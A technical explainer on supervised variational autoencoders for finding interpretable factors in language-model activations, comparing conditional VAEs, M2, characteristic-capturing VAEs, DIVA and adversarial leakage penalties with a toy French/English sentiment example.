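# Supervised variational autoencoders for finding interpretable factors in neural network activations

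## What a supervised variational autoencoder does with a network's activations

A supervised variational autoencoder is a pair of small neural networks. One compresses data into a short list of numbers, and the other rebuilds the data from that list. Training also makes some of the numbers agree with human-supplied labels. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work internally, can apply it to the activations, or intermediate results, of a larger network such as a language model. They hope to get one number for each property they care about, so that they can read the number to check whether the property is present and change the number to change what the model does. The variational autoencoder dates from 2013. So far, few published studies have applied the supervised version to language-model activations.

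### One activation vector

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation and written $h$. In a model with a few billion parameters, $h$ typically has several thousand entries. For example, about halfway up the stack, the activation at the last word of "The film was wonderful" presumably encodes that the text is English, that it is praise, and that its topic is a film, along with much other information relevant to predicting the next word.

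These facts do not each have their own entry. The usual explanation is superposition, which *SLAM* (2026) summarises as individual neurons representing linear combinations of many features. A high value at one entry might come from praise, the past tense, the topic of cinema or some mixture of them, and we cannot tell which from that entry alone.

Some recent work finds the raw entries easier to interpret than this. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports that the sign (plus or minus) of a single entry carries content, and that signs alone account for 56–94% of top-5 accuracy in its tests. But it also catalogues at least 37,000 concepts per model, far more than a model of this size has entries. Many concepts must therefore share each entry, so getting one number per property still requires constructing it. The paper says its results do not refute superposition.

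Here, "factor" means what *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) calls a concept, which is a hidden variable behind the text that a person can interpret, such as topic, sentiment, syntactic role or tense. The paper lets these variables depend on one another in any way.

### From autoencoder to variational autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which maps an activation vector $h$ to a shorter vector $z$ (the latent), and a decoder, which maps $z$ back to an approximation $\hat h$. Training adjusts both to reduce the reconstruction error, usually the squared distance $\|h-\hat h\|^2$, over a large set of activations. If $h$ has 4,096 entries and $z$ has 50, the autoencoder can reconstruct $h$ accurately only by using regularities in the activations.

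Compression does not make the individual entries of $z$ readable. Applying an invertible map to a trained autoencoder's latent, and the inverse map at the start of the decoder, leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. A latent with one coordinate for sentiment can therefore have the same error as a latent that spreads sentiment over all fifty coordinates. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013), which introduced the variational autoencoder, treats it as well known that reconstruction alone does not yield useful representations.

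Their model replaces the single code with a probability distribution over codes. Given $h$, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every coordinate, and the latent is a random draw from the corresponding Gaussian:

$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If a coordinate has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.2, and the noise is −0.5, its value is 1.4.

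Writing the draw this way makes it possible to calculate how the loss would change if $\mu$ and $\sigma$ changed slightly, which gradient descent requires. A bare random draw doesn't provide that derivative, but once all the randomness is in $\epsilon$, which depends on none of the parameters, $z$ is a differentiable function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Kingma and Welling say the more direct way of estimating the gradient had too much variance to be practical. With the rewritten draw, they found that one sample per example was enough when they trained on batches of 100.

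The model also needs a prior, which is the distribution we assume the latents follow before we observe a particular activation. The standard choice is $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$, which makes the coordinates independent and gives each one mean 0 and variance 1. Independence is a convenient assumption, but real factors are often correlated. For example, language and sentiment would be correlated in a corpus of French complaints and English compliments.

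Training then balances two demands. The decoder should be able to rebuild $h$ from the noisy latent, and the encoder's distribution should stay close to the prior. In symbols, training maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|h)}\big[\log p(h|z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z|h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $q(z|h)$ is the encoder's Gaussian, $p(h|z)$ is the decoder's distribution over activations and $p(z)$ is the prior. If the decoder's distribution is a Gaussian with fixed variance $\tau^2$, the first term is the squared error divided by $-2\tau^2$, plus a constant. Maximising $\mathcal{L}$ is then the same as minimising

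$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z|h)\,\|\,p(z)\big), \qquad \beta = 2\tau^2$$

In practice people often just choose $\beta$ by hand.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two coincide. With a Gaussian encoder and a standard normal prior it has a closed form:

$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right)$$

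The KL term penalizes each coordinate for carrying information about the input. A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every input adds nothing to the penalty, but it also gives the decoder no information. A coordinate with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 adds about 3.8 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). A coordinate stays informative only where it improves reconstruction by more than it adds to the penalty. If the penalty is weighted too heavily, coordinates revert to the prior and carry no information, which is called posterior collapse.

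The two terms are less ad hoc than they look. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, derive the identity

$$\log p(h) = \mathcal{L}(h) + D_{KL}\big(q(z|h)\,\|\,p(z|h)\big)$$

Since a KL divergence is never negative, $\mathcal{L}(h)$ is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to $h$. Raising the bound makes the prior and decoder a better model of the activations and brings the encoder's distribution closer to the true posterior $p(z|h)$, which is the distribution over latents that the prior and decoder imply for $h$. Neither improvement is related to sentiment or any other factor that a person would name.

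Such a model can be trained on activations. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) fitted ensembles of variational autoencoders, trained without labels, to language-model activations from a fixed layer to test whether activation space is flat. For 500 random pairs in each of four datasets, they divided the length of the shortest path between the two latents, measured through the decoder, by the straight-line distance between them. Many ratios were well above 1, which they took as evidence against linear geometry.

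The measurement is weak evidence for preferring a nonlinear encoder and decoder to a single straight direction per factor. The ratio's denominator is a distance in latent space, so a perfectly linear decoder that stretched the latents tenfold would also give a ratio of ten. Their behavioural experiments provide more direct evidence. A nonlinear method of changing activations did better than a linear one on two small models, although it was built on kernel principal component analysis and not on an autoencoder.

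### Adding labels

If the coordinates of a latent have no names, someone has to work out what each one means. Sparse autoencoders are the most common approach to this in current interpretability work. They use a latent much longer than $h$, with only a few entries active on any one input, in the hope that each entry corresponds to one concept. People then name the entries after training. Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) point out in *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics*, a survey of autoencoders for language, that without supervision the features may not match the ones a given task needs. Labels address this directly, and they can also be added to a sparse autoencoder, as in *AlignSAE* (2025).

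In a supervised variational autoencoder, the latent has two parts, $z = [z_c; z_r]$. The labelled coordinates $z_c$ have one entry for each label, and training pushes each entry to match its label. The free coordinates $z_r$ carry whatever else the decoder needs in order to rebuild $h$. (Some papers call these residual dimensions. They have no connection with the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output.)

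The simplest way to supervise $z_c$ is to pass each entry through the sigmoid function $s(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns any number into a probability, and to compare the result with a label $y_j$ that is 0 or 1:

$$L_{label} = -\sum_j \Big[ y_j \log s(z_{c,j}) + (1-y_j)\log\big(1-s(z_{c,j})\big)\Big]$$

The full loss is the reconstruction error, plus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, plus a weight $\lambda$ times $L_{label}$. Each label has its own term, so one example can carry several labels at once (multi-label supervision). *LatentGuard* (Shu, Li and Li, 2025) uses a loss of this form to control when a language model refuses a request.

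A toy example will serve from here on. Someone collects short sentences, labels each for language (French or English) and for sentiment (positive or negative), runs them through a language model, and saves one activation per sentence. There are two labelled coordinates, $z_1$ for language and $z_2$ for sentiment. An ideal latent would look like this:

| Sentence | Language label (French = 1) | Sentiment label (positive = 1) | $z_1$ | $z_2$ |
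|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film was wonderful | 0 | 1 | −2 | +2 |
| The film was dreadful | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Le film était merveilleux | 1 | 1 | +2 | +2 |
| Le film était affreux | 1 | 0 | +2 | −2 |

Only the signs matter here, not the size 2. The label term pushes a coordinate toward large values, while the KL term pushes it toward small ones. Moving a coordinate from 2 to 4 lowers its label loss from 0.13 to 0.02 but raises its KL term by 6 nats. With $\lambda$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1, and ignoring reconstruction, the coordinate would settle at about 0.4.

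The free coordinates would hold everything else, such as the topic (a film), the length of the sentence and the strength of the adjective. They would have the same distribution of values for French and English sentences, so that nobody could guess the language from them. Any information about language in them is leakage. One could then encode "The film was wonderful", change $z_1$ from −2 to +2, keep the other coordinates fixed, decode, and get something close to the activation the model computes for "Le film était merveilleux".

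The loss does not guarantee that $z_1$ encodes only language or that the free coordinates encode none of it. The label term only trains $z_1$ to predict the language. French and English activations probably differ in more ways than one number can record, so the free coordinates may well encode language too, because that improves reconstruction. And if most of the French sentences in the collection are praise, $z_1$ can encode sentiment and still match its label.

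### Three claims a user might make

Someone who says such a model works could mean that the label can be read from the latent, that the factors are separated, or that changing the latent changes behaviour as intended. Zhang and colleagues formally define each of these, along with a fourth property for combining factors, and their definitions show how much the claims differ.

By one definition, a factor can be read from the latent if some simple function of the latent recovers its value and decoding preserves it. For a labelled coordinate, that function is the sigmoid $s$, and accuracy on held-out sentences tests whether it recovers the value. The standard way to run the same test on raw activations $h$ is with a linear probe, a classifier that computes $s(w \cdot h + b)$ with learned weights $w$ and bias $b$. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses probes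 on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to look for concepts the model was told to avoid, and excludes the runs in which the model mentioned them anyway. This design assumes that a concept may be readable inside a model even when it is absent from the output. A supervised variational autoencoder should at least make labelled factors readable, since the label term trains each labelled coordinate as a classifier, but a user who needs only that could use a probe, which takes less compute to train.

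Separation, in the survey's terms, means that the latent space divides into one subspace per factor plus a remainder, and that variation in each factor stays within its own subspace, apart from some tolerated leakage. In the toy example, language would affect only $z_1$. Separation can fail completely even with perfect accuracy on $z_1$, because all the free coordinates could also encode language.

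The survey defines control in terms of an edit that replaces the part of the latent belonging to one factor and then decodes the result. The output must show the intended value of that factor with at least a stated probability, and every other factor must stay within a stated distance of its original value. An edit that changes English into French but also turns praise into complaint meets the first requirement and fails the second.

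Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. The common method, which *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes, needs no autoencoder. It adds to $h$ a scaled copy of the difference between the mean activation on prompts that the model refuses and the mean on prompts that it answers. With a supervised variational autoencoder, the user changes a labelled coordinate and replaces the original activation with the decoded one.

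Isolating a factor in one coordinate does not guarantee that editing the coordinate will control the network's behaviour. Suppose $z_1$ isolates language perfectly at the last word of the sentence. Editing it may do nothing, because later layers can still pick up the language from the activations at earlier words, which the edit leaves unchanged. The edit may also give the decoder a combination of coordinates that was rare in training, and the decoder may then return an activation unlike any that the network produces on its own. Behaviour would change, but for reasons that have little to do with French. Simply shifting the activations along one direction may well get a model to write French, even when dozens of coordinates encode the language, so control does not require isolating the factor either.

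### Language variational autoencoders are a different thing

Language variational autoencoders have an older and much larger literature, which uses the same vocabulary and often the same example factors, especially sentiment. These models encode a whole sentence into a latent and generate a sentence from it. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) describes one of them, Optimus, in detail. Optimus combines two early transformer models, using BERT as the encoder and GPT-2 as the decoder. It can generate a sentence from only the latent and a start-of-text marker, because the latent holds all the information that generation requires.

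An autoencoder for activations sits inside an existing model whose weights stay frozen. It takes $h$ as input and outputs $\hat h$, and the frozen model's remaining layers produce any text. The survey's definitions are for models that take in sentences and produce text, so applying them to activations means including the frozen model's layers before and after the autoencoder.

This limits what a success with a language variational autoencoder can show. In Optimus, the latent is the only route from the input sentence to the output, whereas in a frozen network the unedited activations at other positions also affect the output. Optimus was also built around its latent, whereas the latent of an activation autoencoder is supposed to describe a network that developed without one. Reconstruction error in Optimus produces a sentence that differs somewhat from the original, and a reader can see the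 difference. In a frozen network, it produces a slightly wrong activation that the later layers then process, so the model's behaviour can change before anyone edits a latent coordinate.

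## Ways of building labels into the latent space

For each label, the loss described above trains a classifier to predict that label from one coordinate. Researchers have also fed labels to the decoder, treated missing labels as unknowns to infer, and made the prior depend on the label. These choices change the generative model, which is the assumed process of drawing latents from a prior and then drawing the data from the decoder's distribution. They also change what a user can edit afterwards.

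Nearly all the evidence comes from variational autoencoders (VAEs) trained on images, mostly of faces and digits. The same formulas apply if the input is an activation $h$ instead of an image, but it is much less clear whether the results also hold for activations.

### The conditional VAE

In a conditional VAE, both the encoder and the decoder receive the label $y$ as an extra input. *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models* (Sohn, Yan and Lee, 2015) introduced the model for a different task, predicting a complex output from a picture. In one experiment, the model completed a handwritten digit from a quarter of it, and the latent $z$ represented the different ways the digit could continue.

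To use the model with labels, one conditions on the label instead of the picture. The recipe takes $y$ as given, draws $z$ from $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ and draws $h$ from $p(h|z,y)$. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the activation given its label:

$$\log p(h|y) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z|h,y)}\big[\log p(h|z,y)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z|h,y)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Sohn and colleagues also allow a prior that depends on the condition. The fixed prior is better for editing because it puts some pressure on $z$ to have the same distribution whatever the label is.

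The sentence "The film was wonderful" has the label vector $y = (0, 1)$, for English and positive. The encoder receives the sentence's activation together with $y$ and outputs $z$, which should hold other properties such as topic and length. Decoding the same $z$ with $(1, 1)$ should give the activation for "Le film était merveilleux", and decoding it with $(0, 0)$ should give the one for "The film was dreadful". Because $y$ supplies the labels, no coordinate of $z$ is reserved for them. Adding another binary label only adds one entry to $y$.

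Users can also try values of $y$ other than 0 and 1. *Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders* (Klys, Snell and Zemel, 2018) scaled the label by factors of up to 3 to get more or less of an attribute in pictures of faces. The decoder never received a label of 3 in training, so there's no particular reason to expect it to mean "very positive".

A conditional VAE takes the language label as an input, so it can't identify the language of a new sentence. Someone would have to supply the label or train a separate probe to predict it.

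It can also fail at editing, because the decoder may ignore $y$. Creswell, Mohamied and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Information Factorization*, point out that this can happen when the label vector is small compared with the other inputs. A label vector with two entries next to an activation with 4,096 is a rather extreme case. Creswell and colleagues tested a variant on faces whose encoder predicts the label instead of receiving it, and found that changing the label while keeping $z$ fixed could have unpredictable effects. They argue that if the attribute doesn't change at all, $z$ must already contain it.

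The objective only weakly discourages the encoder from repeating the label in $z$. Averaged over the data, the KL term equals the mutual information between $z$ and the encoder's inputs, plus a penalty if the codes as a whole don't follow the prior. Repeating the label can add at most the label's entropy to the mutual information. For a binary label that splits the data evenly, that entropy is $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats. This is a small penalty, and a decoder partway through training may well reconstruct better with the copy than without it, although an ideal decoder would gain nothing because it already has $y$.

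### Inferring the missing labels: M2

Someone could collect a language model's activations for a million sentences in an afternoon but only have the budget to label two thousand of them. *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models* (Kingma, Rezende and colleagues, 2014) proposes a model for this situation, M2, which treats the label as a latent variable that is sometimes observed.

Its recipe draws a label $y$ from a distribution $p(y)$, draws $z$ independently from $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$, and draws $h$ from $p(h|y,z)$. The decoder therefore has the same inputs as in a conditional VAE. The additions are the prior over labels and a classifier $q(y|h)$ that infers the label from the data. For a labelled example, training maximises

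$$B(h,y) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|h,y)}\big[\log p(h|y,z) + \log p(y) + \log p(z) - \log q(z|h,y)\big]$$

which is a lower bound on $\log p(h,y)$. For an unlabelled example, it averages this bound over every possible label, using the classifier's probabilities as weights, and adds the entropy $H$ of those probabilities:

$$\log p(h) \ge \sum_y q(y|h)\,B(h,y) + H\big(q(y|h)\big)$$

The sum is what makes M2 expensive with several labels. Suppose that an unlabelled sentence is clearly in French but its tone is doubtful, and the classifier gives probability 0.99 to French and 0.4 to positive. If it treats the two labels as independent, the four combinations have these weights:

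| Combination | Weight |
|---|---|
| French, positive | 0.396 |
| French, negative | 0.594 |
| English, positive | 0.004 |
| English, negative | 0.006 |

Each combination needs its own pass through the encoder and decoder. Four passes are manageable, but the number doubles with each added binary label. Ten labels have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, so a batch of 100 unlabelled activations would take 102,400 passes. Twenty labels would take more than a million passes per activation.

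Kingma and colleagues acknowledge that the computation grows linearly with the number of classes, and say that extending the method to multi-label problems would need approximations, such as dropping the unlikely terms. In the example above, the two French combinations hold 99% of the weight, so the other two could be dropped. This would help less early in training, when the classifier is still unsure of most labels.

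M2's classifier $q(y|h)$ also needs an extra loss term, because it appears only in the combined bound's terms for unlabelled examples and so would not learn from the labelled ones. Kingma and colleagues add an ordinary classification loss with a weight $\alpha$, which they set to 0.1 times the number of examples. *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020) argues that this amounts to two separate models instead of a single model guided by both generation and classification, and attributes M2's limited accuracy to the imbalance between these two goals.

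Still, M2 made good use of scarce labels on images, the data it was designed for. With 100 labelled handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones, it had a test error of 12.0%, against 25.8% for a nearest-neighbour classifier. Training M2 on another VAE's latents instead of on pixels reduced the error to 3.3%. Activations are already learned representations, so M2 might do well on them without the extra VAE, but this is a guess.

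To edit an input, we keep $z$, change $y$ and decode, as in the conditional VAE. *Capturing Label Characteristics in VAEs* (Joy, Schmon et al., 2020) argues that this is the wrong way to edit because a label's value is only a small part of what the label is about. Many different things can make a face look young. If $y$ records only "young", all the details have to go into $z$, where they mix with the details belonging to every other label. The same would happen with sentiment. Flipping $y$ from positive to negative would leave in $z$ whatever made "wonderful" different from "pleasant" or "hilarious", and the decoder would have to combine it with a negative label. The decoder has also never encountered a value of $y$ between positive and negative.

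### Supervising chosen coordinates directly

The third option keeps the ordinary VAE's recipe, in which $z = [z_c; z_r]$ comes from $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ and $h$ comes from $p(h|z)$. Labels play no part in how the model supposes the data arise. They enter only through a classifier trained alongside it. Writing $\mathcal{L}(h)$ for the usual lower bound, training maximises

$$\sum_{\text{all}} \mathcal{L}(h) + \alpha \sum_{\text{labelled}} \mathbb{E}_{q(z|h)}\big[\log q(y|z_c)\big]$$

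The loss for an unlabelled example leaves out the second term, so there is no sum over combinations. The loss for the four film sentences is of this type, as is LatentGuard's.

With several labels, it matters what each classifier can read. Joy and colleagues note that if one classifier reads all of $z_c$ then the labels' information will generally be mixed together within it. They restrict the classifier for label $i$ to that label's own part of the latent:

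$$\log q(y|z_c) = \sum_i \log q_i\big(y_i|z_c^i\big)$$

The simplest case assigns one coordinate to each label and uses a sigmoid of that coordinate as the classifier, so ten labels need ten very small classifiers. Because the language classifier's only input is $z_1$, the information it needs to predict language must be in $z_1$. Information about language can also be in $z_2$ or the free coordinates.

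To turn "The film was wonderful" into French, the user changes $z_1$. The model has no distribution for $z_1$ given "French", so the user has to choose the new value. The average of $z_1$ over the French training sentences is a natural choice.

Unlike the label in M2, $z_2$ is continuous. The label loss trains it as evidence that the sentence is positive, not as a measure of how strong the praise is. "The film was pleasant" is mild but clearly praise, so it could get the same value as "The film was wonderful". A sentence that mixes strong praise with sarcasm could get a value near zero. The reconstruction term might bring $z_2$ closer to the strength of the praise, since the decoder could use that information, but the objective doesn't require it.

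Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *Learning Invariances for Interpretability using Supervised VAE*, use a model of this kind to find out what a classifier ignores. Only $z_c$ feeds their classifier, so changes to $z_r$ should produce new inputs that get the same classification. Their model has one encoder that receives the label, for training, and another that does not, for use on new data. They maximise

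$$\begin{aligned} &b\,\mathbb{E}[\log p(h|z)] - b\,D_{KL}\big(q(z|h,y)\,\|\,p(z)\big) \\ &- (1-b)\,D_{KL}\big(q(z|h,y)\,\|\,q(z|h)\big) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\log p(y|z_c)] \end{aligned}$$

where $b$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between reconstruction and classification. The third term pulls the two encoders together, so that the one without access to the label learns to produce nearly the same latents.

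On handwritten digits, they replaced $z_r$ with random noise, decoded, and classified the resulting picture. The predicted digit stayed the same more often than with M2. For a "3", varying the free coordinates changed features such as the width of the upper and lower halves, which suggests that the classifier doesn't depend on these features. The test is somewhat lenient because it uses the model's own classifier to label the new pictures. It would be better to use a separately trained classifier.

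The model was also more accurate than M2 on harder images. Its best results were 90.8% against 84.4% on photographs of house numbers, and 73.6% against 63.1% on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of objects. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez put this down to M2's having been designed for partly labelled data, while their comparison used full labels. They set $\alpha$ to values between 60 and 14,000, depending on the dataset, so a weight that works for one collection of activations probably won't work for another. (The conflict between the classification loss and the standard normal prior makes the tuning harder still.)

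Leakage is the main problem with direct supervision. If $z_r$ also encodes the language, an edit to $z_1$ leaves the decoder with conflicting information. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) gives an example from handwritten digits, using an autoencoder with one code for the digit's class and another for its style. The reconstructions were nearly indistinguishable from the originals. But when the two codes were drawn independently, only 16% of the pictures showed the requested digit, compared with 10% expected by chance. Most of the pictures showed one of a few digits, whichever digit was requested. Using a prior that depended on the class restored the intended digits, so the decoder could draw all ten and the failures came from the combinations of codes. An edit that changes one code and keeps the other can create the same kind of unfamiliar combination.

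### Giving each label its own continuous latents

Joy and colleagues designed the characteristic-capturing VAE to hold everything associated with a label, including the kind and degree, in latents reserved for that label. Its recipe starts with the labels and works towards the data:

$$y \sim p(y), \qquad z_c^i \sim p(z_c^i|y_i), \qquad z_r \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I), \qquad h \sim p(h|z_c,z_r)$$

Here $z_c^i$ is a block of one or more coordinates for label $i$. Its prior is a Gaussian, and a small trained network computes the mean and variance from the label. The decoder never receives $y$, so any information it uses about sentiment has to come through the latents.

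Suppose that the sentiment block has two coordinates, and that training has centred positive sentences at $(2, 0)$ and negative ones at $(-2, 0)$, with standard deviation 1 in each direction. The encoder might then place some English sentences as follows:

| Sentence | Sentiment label | Sentiment block |
|---|---|---|
| The film was wonderful | positive | (3.0, 0.5) |
| The film was pleasant | positive | (1.2, 0.4) |
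| The film was hilarious | positive | (2.5, −1.5) |
| The film was dreadful | negative | (−2.9, 0.3) |
| The film was dull | negative | (−1.3, 0.6) |

This gives the user several ways to edit. Drawing from the negative prior and decoding turns "wonderful" into a complaint, and drawing again gives a different one. Moving from $(3.0, 0.5)$ to $(1.2, 0.4)$ weakens the praise without changing the label. Copying the block from "The film was hilarious" transfers that sentence's kind of praise. The language block would work the same way, although differences of degree are less meaningful for a label like French.

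The table's separate axes for strength and kind are an assumption, however. The model would fit equally well if the sentiment block were rotated and its priors and decoder adjusted to match, but the first coordinate would then mix strength with kind. The identifiable VAE, a related model with label-dependent priors, comes with conditions under which the data determine such axes.

Deriving the objective takes one extra step, because the bound calls for an encoder that knows the label, $q(z|h,y)$, and the model only has an encoder $q(z|h)$ and a classifier $q(y|z_c)$. Bayes' rule supplies the missing distribution:

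$$q(z|h,y) = \frac{q(y|z_c)\,q(z|h)}{q(y|h)}, \qquad q(y|h) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|h)}\big[q(y|z_c)\big]$$

Substituting this into the bound gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|h)}\left[\frac{q(y|z_c)}{q(y|h)}\,\log\frac{p(h|z)\,p(z|y)}{q(y|z_c)\,q(z|h)}\right] + \log q(y|h) + \log p(y)$$

The fraction in front of the logarithm weights each draw of $z$, so that draws that fit the label better count for more. If the encoder produces two draws for a positive sentence, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 of being positive, then $q(y|h)$ is about 0.75 and the weights are 1.2 and 0.8.

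The term $\log q(y|h)$ is a classification loss. It follows from the derivation of the objective with a weight of 1, whereas Kingma and colleagues had to add a classification loss to M2 separately. Joy and colleagues report that increasing the weight had little effect on accuracy, which they count as a strength of the approach. The prior also helps the classifier by pulling a positive sentence's block toward the centre for positive sentences, rather than toward zero as a standard normal prior would.

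Unlabelled examples again require a sum over label combinations. When that sum has too many terms, Joy and colleagues use a looser bound based on labels drawn from the classifier. The looser bound matters in practice because the 18 labels they used for celebrity faces have 262,144 possible combinations.

They tested the model on those faces and on chest X-rays. With every example labelled, its accuracy on faces was 90.0%, barely above M2's 89.3%. Its advantage in editing was larger, though the transfer was still far from exact. They transplanted the labelled latents of one picture into another and used a separately trained classifier to measure how much the log-probabilities of the labels changed, ideally zero. On faces the average change was 0.76 for their model and 1.14 for M2. If these are natural logarithms, the probabilities were off by a factor of about 2.1 on average, compared with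 3.1 for M2. On X-rays the average changes were 1.08 and 1.42.

A block large enough to encode everything associated with a label can also encode things that merely occur with it. In the face model, the latent for "necktie" also encoded whether the person wore a shirt or had a bare neck. Joy and colleagues present this as a success, and it probably is one for editing portraits, but it's a problem for interpretability because someone who reads the coordinate as "necktie" would be wrong about what it measures. A block with more coordinates can describe the factor more fully, but it can also encode more of these co-occurring features.

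### DIVA and several known sources of variation

*DIVA* (Ilse, Tomczak and colleagues, 2019) divides the latent into three blocks to train classifiers that work under conditions absent from training, such as on tissue images from a hospital that uses a different stain. Two blocks are for known factors, $z_d$ for the domain (the hospital) and $z_y$ for the class (the diagnosis), and $z_r$ takes the rest. In the film example, language could be the domain and sentiment the class.

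DIVA combines label-dependent priors with explicit classifiers:

$$\begin{aligned} &\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(h|z_d,z_y,z_r)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z_d|h)\,\|\,p(z_d|d)\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z_y|h)\,\|\,p(z_y|y)\big) \\ &- \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z_r|h)\,\|\,p(z_r)\big) + \alpha_d\,\mathbb{E}[\log q(d|z_d)] + \alpha_y\,\mathbb{E}[\log q(y|z_y)] \end{aligned}$$

Each additional factor would require another block, KL term, classifier and weight to tune. Each block has its own encoder, because Ilse and colleagues found that sharing parameters between the encoders made the classifier generalise less well. To edit a factor, one replaces its block, for instance with a sample from its prior given the new label.

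DIVA was trained on handwritten digits rotated by five of six angles and tested on the sixth. Its average accuracy was 97.2%, compared with 95.8% for the best of four earlier methods. Joy and colleagues included a modified DIVA in their transplant test on faces, where its average change was 0.94, between the results for M2 and their own model. They attribute much of its performance to a heavier weight on the classifier, which they say made the reconstructions worse.

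The separation in DIVA was incomplete even on the rotated digits, where the model's assumed generative process matches how the data were made. When Ilse and colleagues plotted each block with two coordinates, the domain block clustered by angle and the class block by digit, as intended. But one coordinate of the remainder was correlated with the angle, and images of the digit 1 clustered in a corner of the remainder's plot. They clustered because the remainder had learned line thickness and digit width, and ones are narrow. Width is a legitimate part of style, but it also carries some information about the class. Any method that tries to remove all label information from the free coordinates has to deal with such features.

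### Penalising label information in the free coordinates

The conditional subspace VAE of Klys and colleagues, like the characteristic-capturing VAE, gives each label a block of latent coordinates with a label-dependent prior. In their experiments, each block is two-dimensional and the priors are fixed in advance. The prior is a tight Gaussian at the origin for one value of the label and a wider Gaussian centred at $(3, 3)$ for the other. The remaining latent coordinates have a standard normal prior.

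The recipe assumes that $z_r$ is independent of the labels, but Klys and colleagues note that minimising the usual bound won't make it so. They add a penalty on the mutual information between them,

$$I(y; z_r) = H(y) - H(y|z_r)$$

The entropy $H(y)$ is fixed by the data, so reducing the mutual information means raising $H(y|z_r)$, the uncertainty about the label that remains once $z_r$ is known. To estimate that uncertainty they train an adversary $r(y|z_r)$, a network that predicts the labels from the free coordinates. The VAE then minimises

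$$\begin{aligned} &-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(h|z_c,z_r)\big] + D_{KL}\big(q(z_c|h,y)\,\|\,p(z_c|y)\big) \\ &+ D_{KL}\big(q(z_r|h)\,\|\,p(z_r)\big) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[H\big(r(y|z_r)\big)\big] \end{aligned}$$

while the adversary maximises $\mathbb{E}[\log r(y|z_r)]$. Training thus improves the adversary's guesses and at the same time changes the encoder so that the guesses become as uncertain as possible. In practice each term has its own weight. Klys and colleagues searched for good values and settled on 20 for reconstruction, 10 for the adversary's entropy, 1 for the KL term on the labelled blocks and 0.2 for the one on the free coordinates.

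To edit an example, the user encodes only $z_r$, chooses a point in the plane of the desired attribute, and sets the other planes to the origin. For faces, different points in the "glasses" plane gave different rims and sunglasses. Setting the other planes to the origin works when the labels exclude each other, as facial expressions do. For the film sentences, editing the sentiment this way would also reset the language, so the user would have to supply a point for the language as well. The encoder for $z_c$ also takes the label as an input, so reading labels from new activations would require changing that encoder or adding a classifier.

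Klys and colleagues checked their edits with a separate classifier of the finished pictures. All the figures are for faces:

| Model | Facial expressions | Glasses | Facial hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional VAE | 63.0% | 96.0% | 88.9% |
| Conditional VAE with adversary | 62.3% | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| Conditional subspace VAE | 76.2% | 99.6% | 97.8% |

The subspace model did best, but it is doubtful that the penalty is the reason. As the middle row shows, adding an adversary to a conditional VAE made the edits slightly worse. Much of the gain could come from the planes, which give the decoder more information than a single yes-or-no label. Creswell and colleagues, who developed this kind of adversary, report changing "smiling" successfully in more than 90% of test pictures. Their system also has a loss that classifies the reconstructed picture and a second adversary that improves image quality,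 so the results don't necessarily conflict.

For facial expressions, Klys and colleagues could also compare each picture with a photograph of the same person making the target expression. The mean squared error from the target was 91.2 for an unedited picture, 74.3 after editing with the conditional VAE (about 19% lower) and 71.1 after editing with the subspace model (about 22% lower). By this measure, the subspace model has a small advantage over the conditional VAE.

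The penalty causes problems when factors are correlated. If the French sentences in a collection are mostly about wine and the English ones mostly about football, then topic predicts language, and the encoder can satisfy the penalty only by removing topic from the free coordinates too. It must then either encode topic in the language block, which no longer represents only language, or discard it, which makes the reconstruction worse. The penalty also depends on how well the adversary is trained. Language information could remain in $z_r$ in a form that this particular network failed to detect, so tests for leakage should use a fresh classifier.

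*Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025) keeps the same general plan, with label-specific latents, label-free latents and an adversary. It estimates the centre of each class's prior from encoded training examples instead of setting it by hand, as Klys and colleagues did. This seems sensible for activations, since nobody knows beforehand how far apart the French and English classes should be in the latent space.

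### Choosing a design

These designs can be combined. An adversary on $z_r$ works as easily with direct supervision as with a label-dependent prior, and DIVA uses both priors and classifiers. Labels also don't have to be yes-or-no values. Lu, Marathe and Martin (2024) condition an image VAE's latents on text in *Supervising Variational Autoencoder Latent Representations with Language*. They report that their edits matched the described attributes and kept the others constant, although they ran into common barriers to separating the described attributes from the rest.

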